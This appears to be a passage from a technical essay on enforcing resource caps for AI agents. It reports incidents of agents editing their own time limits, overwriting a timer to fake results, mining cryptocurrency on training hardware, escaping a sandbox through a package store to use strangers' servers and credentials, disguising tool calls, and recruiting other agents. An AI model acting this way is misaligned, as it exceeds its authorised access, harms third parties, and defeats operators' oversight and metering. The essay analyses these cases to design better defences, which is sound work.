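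*Kairos* has no resource cap and puts attacks that exhaust resources out of scope. The proxy logs requests to the model provider and lets them all through, so an agent could spend any amount on tokens. The design could support a cap, since the proxy already reads every request and could apply the admission rule before forwarding it. The cap would have to count actions that the monitor is holding. If an agent has $10 and the monitor is holding two $4 orders, a third $4 order must fail, even though no money has left the account. The prototype holds only one group of actions at a time, which makes such cases rarer.

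### Work sent to another machine

Even a perfect limit on one computer's processor time covers only that computer. Suppose an agent in the Linux group above rents a cloud machine with 64 processors, and preparing the request takes 5 milliseconds of local processor time. If the rented machine runs for ten hours, the agent has used 640 processor-hours there, but the local kernel correctly records only the local time.

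Most agents' heaviest computation happens on the provider's computers, where the language model runs. While the model runs for ten minutes, the agent's program waits and uses almost no local processor time. The accounting agent in Mandiant's $50,000 overrun made about four calls a second. If each call took 10 milliseconds of local processor time, the agent used about 4% of one processor, and a quota of half a processor would not have slowed it down.

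A company can extend the cap to several of its own machines if each one reserves processor time from a shared record before it starts a job. This doesn't limit use of machines that belong to someone else, and agents have obtained computing that their operators never meant them to have. The kernel's count of the computing available to an agent's code is complete only if that code cannot reach another machine.

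One practical arrangement splits the agent in two. The framework runs outside the restricted environment and calls the model through a gateway with a spending cap. The agent's scripts run inside, with processor and memory limits and no network connection, so they cannot send work elsewhere as long as the framework offers no tool that does it for them. This works well for analysing a file or testing a program whose components are already installed. It doesn't suit a script that has to download a package or contact a website, and each connection the developer opens for one needs its own limit.

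## Incidents in which agents with general tools escaped a limit

Agents may find other uses for a connection that a developer opens for one purpose. OpenAI trains and tests agents in isolated containers. It gave many of these agents access to an internal package store, a server with copies of software packages, so that they could install programs without contacting the internet directly. In May 2026, agents began using the store to leave messages for one another. They later used it to reach the internet, and in July they ran code on another company's servers.

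The containers could also include a shell, Python and a browser. General tools like these are the main obstacle to complete mediation, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do with them. If an agent can only search a catalogue, message its user and order an approved item, the developer has three tools to examine, and only one spends money. With a shell, the developer would have to examine every program the agent could write. Network access adds other people's machines, which run software the developer has never seen. Passwords and access keys let the agent act as another customer, whose account is then charged. The routes to a resource then depend on undiscovered flaws and on passwords that strangers have left in public.

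Some credentials have no limit at all. When an outsider stole METR's model key, METR had no way to set a limit on that kind of key. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill that might have revealed the theft, and METR's own tests used so many tokens that heavy traffic looked normal (METR, 2026).

### Five ways around a cap

Runaway loops get past a cap when the counter is missing or late. An agent with general tools has five ways to get around even a counter that works perfectly.

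| Failure | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can write to the limit or the meter | It changes a two-hour time limit to four hours | Observed |
| The agent finds an uncounted route to the same resource | It runs its own job on hardware that its operator rented for something else | Observed |
| The agent obtains resources outside the principal's accounts | It runs code on another company's servers | Observed |
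| The agent gets someone else to spend | It persuades another agent to use up its budget | Observed between agents, only argued for people |
| The agent makes a commitment that is billed later | It starts a subscription that charges after the task ends | Only argued |

### Limits and timers within the agent's reach

The AI Scientist is a system that proposes machine-learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper about the results. Its developers at Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia set a time limit for its experiments. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), when an experiment ran over the limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives an example in which the system changed the limit from two hours to four.

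The developers describe these edits as attempts and acknowledge that the system had minimal sandboxing (isolation from the rest of the machine). A limit in code that the agent can edit is not tamperproof, whether or not a particular edit takes effect. A simple repair is to have a separate program start each experiment and kill it after two hours, so that the agent can't gain time by rewriting the experiment.

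Agents can also tamper with meters. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on programming tasks. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program returned an answer that the scoring software had already calculated and prevented the timer from measuring the real running time, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. A table in a forum copy of the article shows that o3 cheated in 6 of 24 runs on a task of this type, by methods that included overwriting the timer.

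That timer determined a score, and no cap depended on it. But a cap on processor time that used the timer would have recorded almost no use, however long the program ran. The tamperproof condition failed because o3's code ran where it could reach the scoring software, just as an agent's Python code can reach a framework's spending counter.

METR also told o3 not to cheat, but this had almost no effect. o3 still planned to cheat in most runs, including 14 of 20 when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. This is direct evidence against relying on a cap that exists only in the agent's instructions.

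Cheating was more than 43 times as common on one set of METR's tasks as on another, perhaps because the models could see all the scoring code in the first set. METR notes that those tasks may also have been harder, and that the software around the model differed between the two sets. Hiding the enforcer's code might reduce the number of attempts, but a cap that depends on secrecy fails once an agent finds the code. People have the same temptation when they control the meter. On rare occasions, the people METR paid to do its tasks for comparison didn't start their own clocks on time.

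### Training hardware used for mining

ROME is a model for agents. Its developers trained it partly by letting it attempt tasks with real tools and rewarding success. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) identifies the team as affiliated with Alibaba. According to the developers' report, *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers early one morning. The traffic included attempts to probe the internal network and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do many calculations to earn digital money.

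The developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. They then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. The agent had also opened a connection to an outside machine that could have let someone control the server remotely. No task included instructions to mine or to open such a connection.

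Axios describes the mining as attempted, but the developers report that the agent did use graphics processors for mining, which took computing away from training and raised costs. They give no figure for the processor time or the money, so their account establishes that this kind of failure happens but not how large it was.

The limit in this case was the sandbox boundary. Complete mediation failed because the agent's code could use the processors and contact outside machines without permission. The firewall was a separate system, so it could record the traffic, but the alerts came after the activity had begun.

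A cap on the servers' total processor time would not have stopped the mining, because the agent used time the company had already set aside for training. The developers would have needed to measure the graphics processing that each task's code used, much as a Linux control group does for ordinary processor time. They could then have set a limit of zero for any task that needed no graphics processing.

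### Other people's computers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It intended to keep the agents away from each other and from the public internet, and it controlled the network separately from the containers in which they ran. The agents exploited flaws in the package store to get out. They then found credentials that users of other services had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI reports that agents used several resources that nobody had given them:

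- They ran code on 41 workers, the programs that process datasets on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.
- They took over a container that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal, and used it to run code and relay traffic.
- From July 9 to 13, they stored files in a stranger's account at a company that OpenAI does not name.
- In a separate episode on July 19, agents created load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among servers, in OpenAI's own cloud environment.

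No limit on OpenAI's accounts could have counted the agents' use of Hugging Face's servers, the rented container or the stranger's storage, because any charges for them went to other customers. Only the network boundary, which included the package store, could have kept the agents to their own allocation.

As an enforcer, the store failed all three of Anderson's conditions. It was a commercial product with many features, far too complex to test exhaustively, and agents exploited at least four flaws in it between May and July. Those flaws let them bypass the network controls, so the check was not always invoked. Some agents also gained administrator access to the store, so it was not tamperproof. The first messages in May did not require a flaw, because OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials, which let them write to the store.

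On July 19, agents also used a known flaw in Linux to take full control of the machine beneath a container. An agent with that control could change the machine's processor and memory limits. A fix or warning for the flaw was already public, so this failure was more avoidable than those involving the unknown flaws in the store.

The agents' records were also unreliable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research found when OpenAI invited them to investigate. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, which log what each agent did, and found at least 96 in which the agent had made a tool call look like a different one. All the cases they found were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving an automated scorer. But a meter that calculated resource use from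 those transcripts would have counted calls that never ran and missed the disguised calls that did.

### Spending through others

About 1,200 agents used the main message board during the July tests. Many had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to trick the scorer. Some of their experiments were likely to ruin the run of the agent that tried them. METR found that a coordinating agent appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to carry out these experiments for the group.

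Every agent could have stayed within its own budget throughout. Suppose 700 agents each have $10 for a separate task, and all of them work on one unauthorized project. They can spend $7,000 on it without breaking any individual cap. The total is within the sum of the budgets, so the conservation law holds, but the principal never agreed to spend $7,000 on that project. The counters work correctly in this example, but the isolation meant to keep each budget tied to its own task fails.

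An agent might also persuade a person to spend. For example, it could ask an employee to buy a subscription with a company card that the agent's cap doesn't cover. This risk is still hypothetical, since none of these incidents involved an agent persuading someone to pay. The practical defence is to count purchases made at an agent's request against its cap, but this works only if people report them.

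The risk that escaped agents will make commitments that are billed later is also still theoretical, although card rules clearly allow such charges. The load balancers in OpenAI's cloud are the closest example. Cloud companies usually charge for a load balancer for as long as it exists, as they do for a rented server. OpenAI later added controls to prevent the creation of load balancers that face the internet.

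### Were these just badly run tests?

Several of these incidents happened in systems with obvious weaknesses, so they might show only that the operators deployed their agents carelessly. The AI Scientist had little isolation, and the program METR was timing could access the timer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models ran with reduced safeguards. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and METR concluded that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat.

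Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. On June 27, for example, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test did not need to stop.

This reply is right about the time limit and the timer. In both cases, the operator could have put the limit or the meter in a separate program with its own permissions, which takes little work and is well understood. It is probably right about much of the ROME case too, because a sandbox for training tasks rarely needs unrestricted connections to outside machines.

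The package store is harder to explain this way. OpenAI took the store offline on July 5 after discovering that agents had gained administrator access. Over two days, it blocked the vulnerable routes and removed the shared credentials from new work. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and on July 8 agents began reaching the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. A more careful operator could have avoided the shared credentials and stopped the tests earlier. But no operator can patch a flaw it doesn't know about, so the only reliable fix was to remove the store, which OpenAI eventually did.

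The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. On May 8, an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not open the Google Drive files the task referred to because it had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through the package store and failed. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Better training might make such attempts rarer, but a cap still has to stop those that occur.

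Even very rare successes matter when an operator runs many agents. If each of n agents independently has a probability p of finding a way out, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 10,000 agents and a chance of one in 10,000 each, the formula gives a chance of about 63% that at least one succeeds. OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. Agents built on the same model tend to behave alike, so their chances are not really independent. The formula also ignores that an agent that finds a route can tell the others, which makes matters worse. On July 10, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users and posted them on the message board. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% soon joined in.

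The incidents are weak evidence that capping an agent with general tools is impossible, since better isolation would have prevented many of them. They are stronger evidence that isolation cannot depend on a large, shared service that nobody has verified. They also cannot show how often well-isolated agents escape, because operators have little reason to publish reports of runs where the limits held.

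### What narrower tools would cost

An operator can remove tools until every remaining route to a resource is metered. OpenAI says its earlier controls "balanced security and utility" because some work needed web access or software packages, but it gives no figures for how much work stricter rules would have prevented. The amount depends heavily on the task. Without a network, an agent can still analyse a file almost as well if the software is already on the machine, but it can't survey this week's news.

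Agents can have some freedom with little loss of security. *The AI Scientist* reports that weak guardrails had benefits as well as risks, and that in every successful run that hit one particular error, the agent fixed it without help. An agent restricted to a menu of preset experiments might have stopped at that error. An enforcer outside the experiment would still let the agent repair the experiment, while removing its permission to change the time limit, which it never needed.

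An operator could put approved packages on a read-only disk in each container, so that agents have no shared package server to attack or to use for messages. Most routine programming would still work, but agents would not have any package that the operator had not anticipated, and someone would have to keep the disk up to date.

Restricting an agent's tools without also restricting its tasks can lead it to look for ways around the limit. The spreadsheet task in May was impossible without internet access, which the agent didn't have, so it looked for another way out. A few days later, an agent that needed a protein database it couldn't reach left a note in the package store asking for the file. Notes like this grew into the first message board. An operator who removes web access should therefore also remove the tasks that depend on it, and let the agent stop and report that a task is impossible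 without penalty.

Operators can also reserve the strictest controls for the agents that could do the most damage, but they have to consider potential costs as well as how secret the data is. METR keeps its most sensitive data behind strict barriers and tries to minimize friction for researchers who use public models. The stolen key gave access only to public models, so it was less protected, even though a thief could run up large bills with it.

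An operator could measure the loss of usefulness from narrower tools by running the same 100 tasks under the same cap, first with general tools and then with narrower ones, and counting how many the agent finishes. If it finishes 80 with an open network connection and 70 without one, the operator can run those 70 tasks without the connection and decide whether the other ten are worth the risk.
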